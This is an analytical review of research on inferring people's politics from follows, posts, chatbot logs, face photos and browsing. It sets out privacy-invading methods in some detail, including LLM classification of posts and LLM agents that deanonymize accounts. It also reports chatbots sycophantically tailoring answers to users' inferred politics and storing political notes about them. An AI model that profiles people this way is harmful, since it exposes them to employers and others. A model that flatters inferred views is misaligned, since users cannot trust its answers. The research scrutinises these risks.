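The accounts a person follows provide much the same kind of evidence as likes for politicians. In a 2015 article listed in *2012 Election*, a research list from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), Pablo Barberá assumed that Twitter users prefer to follow politicians whose views are close to their own. His model treats each person's ideology as a hidden position and estimates the positions that best explain who follows whom. Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of users with known politics to train their regression, but Barberá's method can sort users from left to right without knowing their politics in advance.

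*A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) uses the same kind of evidence to place Twitter users in a two-dimensional political space, drawing on ratings by 421 political scientists of where parties stand, including German ones. Its technique, correspondence analysis, is closely related to the one Kosinski and colleagues used to shrink their table. The article also reports that Barberá's estimates agreed very closely with American voter registrations and campaign contributions. These are better evidence than survey answers because they are official records. But registration doesn't show how someone voted, and campaign donors are usually far more partisan than the average voter.

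Follow lists are now a standard tool. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes them as the main alternative to analysing what users write. It treats networks as more robust evidence and text as more sensitive to timing, and recommends combining the two. A follow list is therefore better evidence of a long-standing leaning than of a recent change of mind, since a Democrat who decides in October to vote Republican may keep following the same senators for years.

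Subscriptions to channels and newsletters probably work similarly, since subscribers also choose whom they want to hear from. If they resemble the pages that Praet and colleagues studied, a subscription to a partisan news channel would be strong evidence and one to a cooking channel would be weak. Following someone can also be less public than liking a page. Praet and colleagues note that Twitter users could put accounts on a private list and read them without appearing among their followers, which hides the choice from an employer who looks at the profile but not from the platform.

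## Language models reading politics from online posts

Most Danes in the study of political likes had not liked a single political post in two years, but people who never endorse a politician online may still write hundreds of comments about films, cars or their children's school. These comments used to be of little use to an outsider. Likes can be recorded as ones and zeros, but someone had to read the comments, and no landlord could afford to pay people to read everything his tenants wrote. Large language models can now do that reading cheaply. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two of these models could tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts, including posts about subjects other than politics.

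The researchers used two sets of posts. The first came from Debate.org, a site where two members argued for and against a proposition over several rounds. Members could state their party on their profiles, and 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats had done so. Everything a person wrote in one debate counted as one text, for a total of 22,265. The person who started each debate had put it in one of 23 categories, such as politics, religion or music.

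The second set came from Reddit, which consists of thousands of forums called subreddits. Reddit has no profile field for party, so Lee and colleagues labeled people by their standing in two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. In September 2024 they collected the comments under each forum's most popular posts, dropped anyone whose comments other users had scored below zero on average, and drew 1,000 people at random from each side. They then gathered up to 100 of each person's recent comments from other subreddits and combined the comments from each subreddit into one text per person. After cleaning, they had 1,992 people and about 46,000 texts. They used GPT-4o to sort the subreddits into the same 23 categories.

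### From one text to one person

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a researcher's own computer. Neither had been trained for this task. The researchers gave GPT-4o a text and a few sentences of instructions telling it to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Llama also needed two sample answers because it kept getting the format wrong.

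The models guessed poorly from a single text. GPT-4o had a macro F1 score of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534, where random guessing would give about 0.5. But the confidence scores helped separate good guesses from bad ones. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts where its confidence was lowest, and scored above 0.8 on those where it was highest.

Lee and colleagues used this to combine the guesses about each person. The simplest method is a majority vote over all of that person's texts. A second method weights each guess by its confidence:

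$$s = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, r_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence for text $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the guess was Republican and 0 if it was Democratic. The method labels the person Republican if $s$ is above one half. A third method keeps only the texts with that person's highest confidence score and takes a majority vote among them.

Suppose a woman has written in four subreddits. The model predicts Democratic for three of them, each with a confidence of 1, and Republican for the fourth, with a confidence of 5. A majority vote classifies her as a Democrat by three to one. Weighting the predictions by confidence gives a Republican score of 5/8, which classifies her as a Republican. The third method, which uses only the most confident prediction, also classifies her as a Republican. If she had written three more texts that the model rated Democratic with a confidence of 1, the weighted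 score would fall to 5/11 and classify her as a Democrat, but the third method would still classify her as a Republican.

That third method usually worked best, and it produced the per-person scores below.

| GPT-4o, macro F1 | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One person, from non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| One person, from political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

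The average Reddit user had about 21 non-political texts, and the method kept between two and three of them. Most of what people write about other subjects therefore reveals very little about their party, but a few texts reveal a lot, so someone who tries to keep her politics private can still reveal them even if she is careful most of the time.

### Revealing topics and politicised forums

On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored almost as high using only a person's religious debates (0.742) as it did using only their political ones (0.750). Science (0.698) and health (0.687) followed, while sports, music, fashion and films revealed much less. Topics ranked similarly for both models and on both sites, but entertainment revealed more on Reddit. This is perhaps because the Reddit comments are more recent, and more of popular culture has become partisan since 2018, when the Debate.org debates end.

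Topics revealed more when their language resembled that of political debate, and generally also when the same people took part in both. Lee and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's confidence in its classifications was high for texts containing words such as "tax", "abortion", "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", and low for texts containing "penny", "foods" and "car". Some of these words are much more common on one side, but Republicans and Democrats on Debate.org used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so counting these two terms would not separate the parties. The model must have picked up what people were saying about abortion, so some of these "non-political" texts stated political opinions.

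The list of subreddits supports this suspicion. GPT-4o classified r/Anarcho_Capitalism and r/AskLibertarians as philosophy, r/FOXNEWS as news, r/climateskeptics as science and r/MarchAgainstNazis as society, so they all counted as non-political. Forums whose names don't suggest politics also contain plenty of it. *Political discussion in non-political online communities* (Community Data Science Collective, 2026) reports that more than half of the sampled comments expressed an opinion on policy in ten non-political subreddits, but in only three political ones.

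Lee and colleagues tried to correct for political remarks in the texts classed as non-political. They trained a separate classifier to recognise political text, removed whatever it flagged, and ran the test again on half of the users. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.799 to 0.722 on Reddit but hardly changed on Debate.org. The true figure for Reddit may be lower still, because the classifier's macro F1 score was only 0.673, so some political comments probably got through. The 0.799 is best read as the score for everything a partisan writes outside openly political forums. That is the relevant figure for an employer, who would not bother to remove political remarks. It is much weaker evidence that a language model can infer a person's party from posts about subjects such as gardening.

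### Committed partisans and missing moderates

Everyone in the Reddit sample had commented in a partisan forum and had generally earned its members' approval. Such people are probably more partisan than the average voter and more likely to bring up politics when discussing other subjects, such as cars. GPT-4o did about equally well on users with high and low average scores in those forums, which slightly eases this concern, but even the low scorers had chosen to comment there. The Debate.org sample is probably unrepresentative too, because its members chose to state their party and enjoyed debating strangers.

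The Reddit labels are guesses. To check them, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two forums and judged which party each writer supported. Their judgments matched the labels 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched 92% of the time. This small test mainly confirms that comments in partisan forums sound partisan, and it can't confirm how the writers voted. Wrong labels could also make the model look less accurate than it is, because correctly identifying a Democrat who posts in r/Conservative would count as an error.

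The study by Lee and colleagues includes no moderates or independents, and its instructions gave the model no way to answer "neither". *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022), an earlier study of Reddit users, tested classification both with and without centrists. When centrists were included as a third group, the classifier still beat its baseline on economic ideology, but its accuracy fell markedly. As with the models trained on likes, the method of Lee and colleagues cannot identify centrists, although low confidence scores might alert an observer to some of them.

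People also don't always vote for their party. With two groups of equal size, macro F1 roughly equals accuracy, so the 0.799 for Reddit means about 80% of the party labels were right. If people vote for their party 90% of the time, those labels would again predict 74% of votes correctly. The 0.685 for Debate.org becomes 65%, about as accurate as predictions from basic demographics. Committed partisans probably vote for their party more than 90% of the time, so 74% may be too low for the people in the Reddit sample, but it is probably too high for the average Reddit user.

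### No training data needed

Lee and colleagues also trained older kinds of classifier, such as logistic regression and random forests, on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. They gave GPT-4o no training examples. It scored lower in this comparison than in the main test, probably because each round used only a fifth of the texts, leaving fewer per person.

| Per person, non-political texts, macro F1 | Debate.org | Reddit |
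|---|---|---|
| Best older classifier, majority vote | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, majority vote | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, weighted by confidence | 0.65 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o was only slightly ahead of the older classifiers when both used the same majority vote. Most of its advantage on Reddit came from weighting by confidence scores. Lee and colleagues did not do this for the older classifiers because, they said, those classifiers do not produce such scores. But logistic regression produces a probability for each text, and weighting by it might have closed some of the gap.

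The larger change is that an observer no longer has to train a model, as the researchers who studied likes did. Someone with GPT-4o needs only the posts and a short instruction. With Llama, they can do this on their own computer, where no AI company can see or refuse the request. Collecting the posts no longer takes much work either. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system in which several language-model agents gather a person's activity on Reddit or Twitter, analyse it and write a profile that covers details such as occupation, health and relationships.

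Lee and colleagues tested two models from 2024, and the newer models available in late 2026 might find more in the same posts. The method could also be improved. It classifies each text separately, so it can't combine a clue from a hunting forum with one from a parenting forum. A model given all of someone's posts at once could do that, but the AutoProfiler researchers found that this approach often missed less obvious details, so they divided the work among agents.

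Tests of newer models measure different things. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. Scripted users chatted with each system about abortion, Catalan independence or climate change, then asked it to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. All six systems placed the users in the right order. However, the users had spent several messages stating their opinions, which made the task much easier than identifying a Republican in a thread about cars. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a harder task, guessing people's party preference from the advertisements they had been shown online. It was right for 41.6% of them, far better than the study's baselines but not accurate enough to act on. Newer models evidently still depend on how much their input reveals, and what people write reveals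 more than the ads they are shown.

Relatively little research examines how language models infer people's politics from online posts. *Position* (2025) surveyed research on privacy and language models and found that only 5.8% of it dealt with inferring personal attributes from indirect evidence.

### From a username to a name

An employer can use a party label inferred from a Reddit account only if he knows which employee owns the account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied how easily language models can identify the people behind online accounts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and used a model to remove the names, links and handles. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the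 rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

An employer would more likely start with a list of names and look for their accounts. Lermen and colleagues tested this too, with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model first summarised what each account revealed about its owner's life. A search based on the meaning of these summaries picked the 100 closest accounts for each LinkedIn profile, and further models chose the best candidate, checked it and gave a confidence score. When the confidence threshold was set so that 90% of the matches were correct, the method found the right account for just over half of the people. When it was set so that 99% were correct, the method found the right account for 45%. An older technique, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

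These people had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were presumably less careful than someone with something to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to identify any truly pseudonymous Reddit or Hacker News users. People who write more are also easier to match. When the researchers split the activity of Reddit film fans into two artificial accounts and tried to match them from film opinions alone, they matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

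In the main LinkedIn test, everyone on the list had an account to find. Most employees don't have one, and this low base rate causes the same problem as in the town of 1,000 voters. Suppose that 50 of a firm's 1,000 employees have an account on some forum. The method finds 25 of them, but it also wrongly assigns an account to 2% of the other 950, which is 19 people. Only 57% of its matches are then correct. The employer can reduce these errors by accepting only matches with higher confidence, but will then identify fewer people. In a separate test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find, their method could identify about 9% of the people who had one, with 90% of its matches correct.

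For the people it does find, linking adds little error to the guess about their vote. If 90% of the links are right, and a wrong link makes the guess a coin toss, then the 74% from the Reddit calculation becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.74 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.716$$

or about 72%. But the calculation leaves out the worst case. People often use a pseudonym precisely so that they can say what they think, and an account may contain a plain statement of how its owner voted. Once an employer knows whose account it is, he has no need to infer anything. The statement is still not proof, since people lie online, but its author had no reason to tailor it to her boss.

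### Chatbots and their own users

Chatbot companies don't have to match conversations to people, because their users log in and often pay by card. The conversations may also be more candid than public posts. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, largely about coursework, practical advice and everyday questions. Two models were then given the conversations and prompted to describe each student's political views. The students rated the descriptions at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT-4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sometimes the models gave no guess, usually when nothing in the conversation touched on politics.

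"Somewhat accurate" is a generous standard, since many people would say it of a vague paragraph about a moderate who cares about fairness. The sample is also tiny. A much larger study suggests that chat histories reveal a good deal about people, though it did not test politics. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed the messages in which people had explicitly described themselves. A language model could still infer country and gender fairly well (F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.76) and age group less well (0.51). Most of the evidence for country and gender appeared in the first 5% of a person's history.

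Chatbots also act on such inferences without being asked. In the student experiment, the models' explanations of political topics moved closer to a student's views, but only where the model had guessed those views correctly. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models survey questions with and without a sentence about the person asking. Without it, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat made much less difference, apparently because the models already answered as if the asker wanted a Democratic answer.

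The effect varies by company and topic. When Timoneda's scripted users asked whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 almost always declined, except with strong conservatives, where it took a position in 35% of its answers. Grok 4.3 also carried its inference over to another issue, so that its answers about gun control depended on what the user had said about abortion.

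Some of these inferences end up in writing. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened new ChatGPT accounts, posed as Democratic or Republican voters, and discussed abortion, guns and other divisive issues without naming a party. In later chats on other subjects, the "Republican" got more answers about the economy and local matters, and the "Democrat" got more about democracy and global matters. The study was small and relied on the researchers' reading of the answers. But ChatGPT had also saved notes about each user to its memory, and one of them began "Strongly supports abortion rights". A husband who picks up his wife's unlocked phone can read a note like that, or ask the chatbot to describe her politics, as Jain and colleagues did.

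## Predicting political orientation from photographs of faces

People can post under a false name or stop posting, but they cannot easily hide their faces. Profile pictures on Facebook and LinkedIn are public by default, and employers see their employees' faces at work. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021), by the psychologist who led the 2013 study of Facebook likes, tested whether ordinary facial recognition software could tell liberals from conservatives by their profile pictures. The software could, but much less reliably than the 2021 paper's best-known figure suggests.

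### From a face to a list of numbers

Kosinski had one profile picture for each of 1,085,795 people, along with their self-reported political orientation. About 978,000 of them used a dating website in the United States, Canada or Britain, and the other 108,000 were American Facebook users who had volunteered their data.

Software found the face in each picture, cropped the image tightly around it and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. An open-source neural network called VGGFace2 then turned the image into a list of 2,048 numbers, known as a face descriptor. Its developers had trained it on 3.3 million photographs to recognise people, so two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists even if the lighting or expression differs. No single number represents a feature such as nose length.

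A standard way to compare two such lists, $a$ and $b$, is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other, and falls as they diverge. In the simplest version of his method, Kosinski calculated a face's average similarity to the faces of liberals and to those of conservatives, and divided one average by the other. If a man's face has an average similarity of 0.31 to the liberals and 0.30 to the conservatives, the method classifies him as liberal. For the main results, Kosinski used logistic regression, as he had with likes, and tested it on people whose data had not been used to fit it. The two methods were about equally accurate, and neither required him to train a neural network to predict political orientation.

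He paired a liberal's face with a conservative's and measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model correctly identified which was which.

| Share of pairs the model got right | All pairs | Same age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Dating site, United States | 72% | 68% |
| Dating site, Canada | 71% | 68% |
| Dating site, Britain | 70% | 65% |
| Facebook, United States | 73% | 71% |

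In earlier studies, people shown such pairs were right about 55% of the time. The Facebook users' answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire distinguished liberals from conservatives in 66% of pairs. A version of the model trained on American dating-site users was right for 71% of pairs on Facebook, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of one website.

### From a pair of faces to a stranger

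The algorithm's 72% accuracy is an AUC, which measures how often it can tell which of two people is the liberal and which the conservative. Simmons (2021), introducing an interview with Kosinski for Stanford's business school, wrote instead that it could predict a person's political ideology 72% of the time. An employer looking at one job applicant has no second face to compare. Converted in the same way as the AUC for likes, the 72% corresponds to classifying about 66% of individuals correctly in an evenly split group. The figure is about 63% for people of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

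Few workplaces have equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. In a firm where one employee in five is liberal, only a third of the employees such a model labelled liberal would be liberal.

Kosinski also left out everyone without a clear leaning. Half of the dating site's users called themselves centrist, chose some other label or did not know. The Facebook sample was even more selective. To count as conservative, for example, people had to describe themselves as conservative, agree that they tended to vote for conservative candidates and disagree that they tended to vote for liberal ones. If 90% of liberals and conservatives vote accordingly, the model could correctly predict about 63% of votes among the half of the dating site's users with a clear leaning. If its predictions for the other half were no better than chance, it would be right for about 56% of all users. That is worse than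 the 64% accuracy Kim and Zilinsky achieved with five demographic facts, although chance may be too pessimistic an assumption for centrists, some of whom presumably look more like one side than the other.

Kosinski argues that his accuracy figures are unlikely to be an upper limit, and that several photographs of each person, sharper images or a network trained specifically on politics would probably improve them. He is likely right that accuracy could be higher, since he used a general-purpose program that is now several years old.

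### Expressionless faces in a laboratory

Profile pictures reflect many choices, such as whether to smile, wear make-up or hold the camera high. In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) tried to remove those choices. They used photographs of 591 people, whose average age was 22, taken at a private American university. Everyone wore a black T-shirt, removed jewellery and make-up, shaved off any facial hair and pulled their hair back. They sat upright, relaxed their faces and looked straight into the same kind of camera.

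The participants also answered five questions about their politics, including how they tended to vote, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from conservative to liberal. They then removed the part of each score that they could predict from age, gender and ethnicity. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.22 with what remained, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When the researchers added age, gender and ethnicity back in, the correlation rose to 0.31.

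A correlation of 0.22 reveals very little about any one person. It accounts for about 5% of the variance in people's scores, and the model's typical error was only 2.4% smaller than if it had predicted the average score for everyone. If both the scores and the predictions followed bell curves, the model would place someone on the correct side of the middle about 57% of the time. Kosinski and colleagues point out that job interviews predict job performance about equally well. By that comparison, the effect is a normal size for psychology, but interviewers also misjudge many people. The researchers accept that the algorithm cannot conclusively determine anyone's views.

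The researchers also reported a correlation of 0.21 for human raters, similar to the software's, but that figure comes from averaging 11 people's ratings of each face. A single rater's judgment had a correlation of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Only 145 faces had 11 or more ratings, and with 13 raters per face, on 59 faces, the correlation fell back to 0.02. The researchers attribute that fall to the small number of faces, but small numbers could also have inflated the 0.21 figure. An employer who studies a photograph is a single rater, and on this evidence learns nothing from the bare face beyond what the person's age, gender and ethnicity reveal.

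The researchers then applied a model built from the white participants' photographs to official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian legislators. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.13 with party, which would mean about 55% accuracy if the parties were equal in size. The model did better than chance even though it was trained on mostly liberal students, but an accuracy this low has almost no practical use.

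### What the models detect

Kosinski's account of his results has changed. In the 2021 interview he rejected comparisons with physiognomy, the practice of judging character from facial features, saying he was studying whole facial images, including style, image quality and the angle of the head. By 2024 he and his colleagues argued that much of the signal comes from stable facial features, and suggested genes, hormones and upbringing as possible causes. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, accept that such models find real patterns but deny that a model's accuracy can show what causes them.

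Demographics explain part of the 2021 result, but apparently not most of it. Comparing only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity reduced accuracy by two to five percentage points. However, the software that estimated ethnicity used only four categories, and Kosinski did not match people by income, religion or region, any of which might affect how they look in a photograph.

Kosinski measured some of the other possible cues directly. Among Facebook users, head angle distinguished liberals from conservatives in 58% of pairs and facial expression did so in 57%, while glasses and facial hair were almost useless. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly, and they looked surprised more often and disgusted less often. All these features together reached 59%, far below the full model's 73%. But a program had estimated these few features only roughly, and Kosinski conceded that better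 measurements of a broader range might explain all of the model's accuracy.

The laboratory photographs make it less plausible that grooming and expression are the whole explanation. Participants had no beards or make-up, and software readings of their expressions did not predict their politics. The correlation was lower than the 0.38 that Kosinski and colleagues calculated for the profile pictures. The missing cues may explain some of that drop, but a model trained on fewer than 600 faces would probably do worse than one trained on a million even with those cues.

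Kosinski released the code and data for the 2021 study but withheld the photographs to protect privacy, so outsiders cannot rerun it exactly, as VentureBeat complained in *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features*. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, by Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), came close to an independent replication. They used 3,288 photographs of candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections and labelled each candidate's political side by party. They turned the pictures grey, because red and blue are party colours in Denmark, and adapted an existing neural network separately for men and women.

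The network was right for 65% of the men at first. The researchers then made heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer, and found that the network was relying partly on shirt collars. When they cropped the men's photographs again to show only the face, accuracy fell to 61%, the same as for women. For members of the national parliament, accuracy was 61% for women and 57% for men. The test groups were fairly small, so these figures could be several points off. Still, the collars show how easily a model meant to judge faces can end up using clothes, even after ordinary cropping.

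Rasmussen and colleagues also found that candidates whom the network classified as right-wing tended to look happier, and that the women among them tended to look more attractive according to another model. These correlations were weak, between 0.11 and 0.17. They may also be specific to politicians, who choose photographs to win votes.

The effect of image quality is harder to judge, because Kosinski mentioned it as a possible cue in 2021 but did not measure it. It can't explain much of the laboratory result, since everyone sat in front of the same camera.

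The most serious remaining doubt about the laboratory study is that participants may have held their heads at different angles. The conservatives had larger lower faces on average, while the liberals had smaller chins, with lips and noses lower in the picture. Andrews and colleagues argue that faces look the way the liberals' did when the head tilts forward. The photographers told participants to keep their chins at a right angle to their bodies, but participants may not have done so precisely. The critics suggest using a bite bar, which people grip with their teeth to keep the head still.

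Kosinski and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They replied that head angle was only weakly related to politics even in profile pictures, with a correlation of 0.10, and that they had averaged each face with its mirror image. But mirroring corrects only for a head turned left or right, not for one tilted forward, and a correlation of 0.10 does not rule out the objection when the result to be explained is only 0.22. The critics have not measured the tilt either. They say the heat map highlights the nostrils and the edge of the jaw, but the study's own description mentions the eyes, the bridge of the nose and the groove above the upper lip. Three-dimensional scans, which Kosinski and colleagues recommend, could resolve the dispute.

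Kosinski has argued that the reason these predictions work matters little for privacy, because nobody can control their expression and head angle all the time. He told Simmons that if liberals started wearing cowboy hats, an algorithm would soon learn to ignore the hats. That is true if the observer keeps retraining the model on people whose politics are known. But the reason does affect which photographs are useful. A model that relies on how people pose for selfies may fail on an identity photo, while one that detects the shape of the jaw would work on both.

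Critics said Kosinski was making a dangerous tool. He replied that he had only tested software that anyone could download, and that start-ups had filed patents on reading character from faces as early as 2008. He wanted lawmakers to act first, and the EU has since banned systems that infer political opinions from biometric data.

### Language models that read images

An observer no longer needs a million labelled faces to try predicting someone's politics from a photograph, because many language models accept images. *I Replicated a Famous Political Psychology Experiment*, a 2026 post on the blog elmerdata.ai, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on greyscale, tightly cropped portraits of 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of Congress. The model identified the party of 76 of them correctly. In a 2010 study, people who judged photographs of Senate candidates were right about 57% of the time.

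This result is weak evidence about how well Claude would do with ordinary people's faces. Claude may have recognised some of these politicians, whose portraits are widely available online. It may also have relied on race and gender, which differ between the parties in Congress. It identified 46 of the 50 Republicans but only 30 of the 50 Democrats, which is roughly what would happen if it guessed "Republican" for most white men. A test on private citizens, matched by age, gender and race, would be much more informative.

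Language models also judge faces when there is no reason to think the judgment is accurate. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji found that GPT-4o consistently rated some faces as more trustworthy or competent than others, and did the same with the faces of primates. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) found that models from Google and OpenAI refused to classify a person in a photograph as gay or not, but often edited an artificial face to "look gay" or "look straight" when asked. Another program could tell the two sets of edited faces apart with 83–88% accuracy. Since the people in the pictures did not exist, the difference could only reflect the models' stereotypes. An employer who got such a model to guess a worker's politics might likewise receive a confident answer based only on stereotypes.

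### Whole photographs

A photograph usually includes more than a face, and the rest can be more revealing. In *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images*, Xi, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on Facebook photographs posted by members of Congress. Because the network could have inferred party from race and gender alone, they used only white men, 68 from each party, with up to 150 photographs each. They tested the network only on politicians who were not in the training data.

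From one photograph, the network named the right party 59% of the time. When its scores were averaged over all of a politician's photographs, it was right for 82% of politicians. If the guesses had been independent, a majority vote over 150 photographs would have been right about 99% of the time. The errors were evidently correlated, as they would be for a Democrat who often poses with soldiers. Flags, military uniforms and ties suggested a Republican, while hard hats, protest signs and the sea suggested a Democrat. Of the people standing next to the politician, 83% appeared to be white in Republicans' photographs and 71% in Democrats'. Human judges used similar cues. On a set of 272 photographs, the majority opinion of 50 people was right for 61%, and the network was right for 64%.

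Politicians post photographs partly to show voters what they stand for, but most other people do not. In *How Polarized Have We Become?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish about 3,900 ordinary Twitter users who followed Donald Trump from 3,700 who followed Hillary Clinton. Predictions from a profile picture were right 56% of the time, and predictions from a single posted picture were right 59% of the time. Trump's followers posted more pictures of sports and vehicles, and Clinton's posted more of crowds and cartoons. Predictions from about 20 tweets were right 68% of the time, and adding pictures raised that only to 69%. Following a candidate doesn't prove support, and some of these users were not American, so more accurate labels might have produced higher figures.

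Newer models can infer more from the same pictures. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues used photographs in which the clues did not come from anyone pictured, and found that more capable models were better at inferring personal facts about the photographs' owner. But many images contain too little information for an inference. When *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) tested models on everyday personal videos, GPT-4o-mini named a person's occupation in only 3.5% of cases, and was right in 77% of those.

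## Web browsing and phone location

Browsing histories and phone locations cover far more of a person's day than photographs or likes do, and hardly anyone creates them for an audience. Even so, four months of browsing and phone use did not predict Germans' votes well in *Predicting Voting Behavior Using Digital Trace Data* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2019).

### Twelve thousand measures of each voter

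The 1,991 participants belonged to an online survey panel and let a company track them from July to October 2017, before and after the federal election of 24 September. A browser add-on recorded every page they opened on their computers and how long they stayed. An app on their phones and tablets recorded which apps they used and which pages they visited in the device's standard browser. In surveys, the participants said whether they had decided on a party before the election, whether they had voted, and for whom.

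Bach and colleagues turned these records into 11,999 measures of each person. Some described general habits, such as using devices at night. Others added up the time spent on popular news sites, public broadcasters and about 80 sites that the researchers considered populist, propagandistic or fake news. Nearly every other measure was the time spent on one particular site or app. The researchers made their predictions with XGBoost, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and can leave out measures that don't help. They trained it on three-quarters of the participants and tested it on the rest.

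They tried to predict votes for only two parties, the right-wing populist AfD and the Greens, because they expected those parties' voters to visit the most distinctive sites.

| Outcome | AUC, demographics | AUC, tracking | AUC, both | Accuracy, tracking | Accuracy, same answer for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided before the election | 0.608 | 0.607 | 0.633 | 72% | 84% |
| Voted at all | 0.667 | 0.605 | 0.654 | 87% | 93% |
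| Voted AfD | 0.575 | 0.581 | 0.624 | 80% | 87% |
| Voted Green | 0.676 | 0.691 | 0.696 | 84% | 90% |

The tracking data predicted party choice about as well as the survey's demographic questions did, and predicted turnout less well. The researchers chose cutoffs that would find some members of the smaller groups, even though this meant more false alarms. With those cutoffs, accuracy was always lower than if the model had given everyone the most common answer. But the AUCs, which don't depend on a cutoff, show that the records contained some information about votes.

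An employer who punished people because the model labelled them AfD or Green voters would usually punish the wrong person. When the model labelled someone an AfD voter, it was right 26% of the time, compared with 13% for a voter picked at random, and it missed 71% of the AfD's voters. Its Green labels were right 21% of the time. The published error rates imply that the test group included only 49 AfD voters and 36 Green voters, so chance could easily have moved these AUCs by a few hundredths.

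The turnout result has another weakness. About 93% of the participants said they had voted, while official turnout was about 76%. Some participants probably said they had voted when they hadn't, which would mean the model was trained on some wrong answers.

Politics was harder to predict from the browsing records than gender or age. The same records distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.86, and people under 25 from everyone else with an AUC of 0.87. Large technology companies might predict politics better, since they have many more users to learn from and can combine browsing with searches and locations. But no single company sees everything a person does online. Bach and colleagues cite estimates that the biggest trackers could reconstruct 62–73% of a typical user's browsing history.

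### Attitudes instead of votes

Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, had even less success. They compared three months of browsing by 1,003 Germans in 2019 with the same people's answers to 15 survey questions on subjects such as immigration, climate change, the European Union and trust in parliament. Their best method, a random forest, produced predictions that correlated at 0.15 with interest in politics and 0.13 with support for a democratic system. The second result did not hold in a stricter test with more repetitions.

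If the scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.15 would mean placing someone on the correct side of the middle about 55% of the time. Interest in politics also doesn't show which political side a person is on. None of the models reliably predicted answers to questions that might show this, such as whether immigrants take jobs from Germans.

Both studies took place in Germany, so the country can't explain why Bach and colleagues found somewhat more, but the features might. Kirkizh and colleagues counted visits to categories of site, such as news, shopping and travel, so visits to a left-wing newspaper and a right-wing one added to the same total, which can show how much news someone reads but not which outlets they read. Bach and colleagues kept the sites separate. The outcomes also differ, since a vote reflects many attitudes at once, while the answer to a single survey question may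 depend partly on its wording or the person's mood.

### Why browsing may reveal less than likes

Most browsing has little to do with politics. In the data that Kirkizh and colleagues categorised, news, blogs and streaming sites together received about 6% of visits, while shopping, finance and other consumer sites received 41%. A visit is also harder to interpret than a like. Someone who likes a politician's page is usually endorsing that politician, but people read newspapers they disagree with, and a job-search site attracts both the unemployed and people with secure jobs who want to know what else is available.

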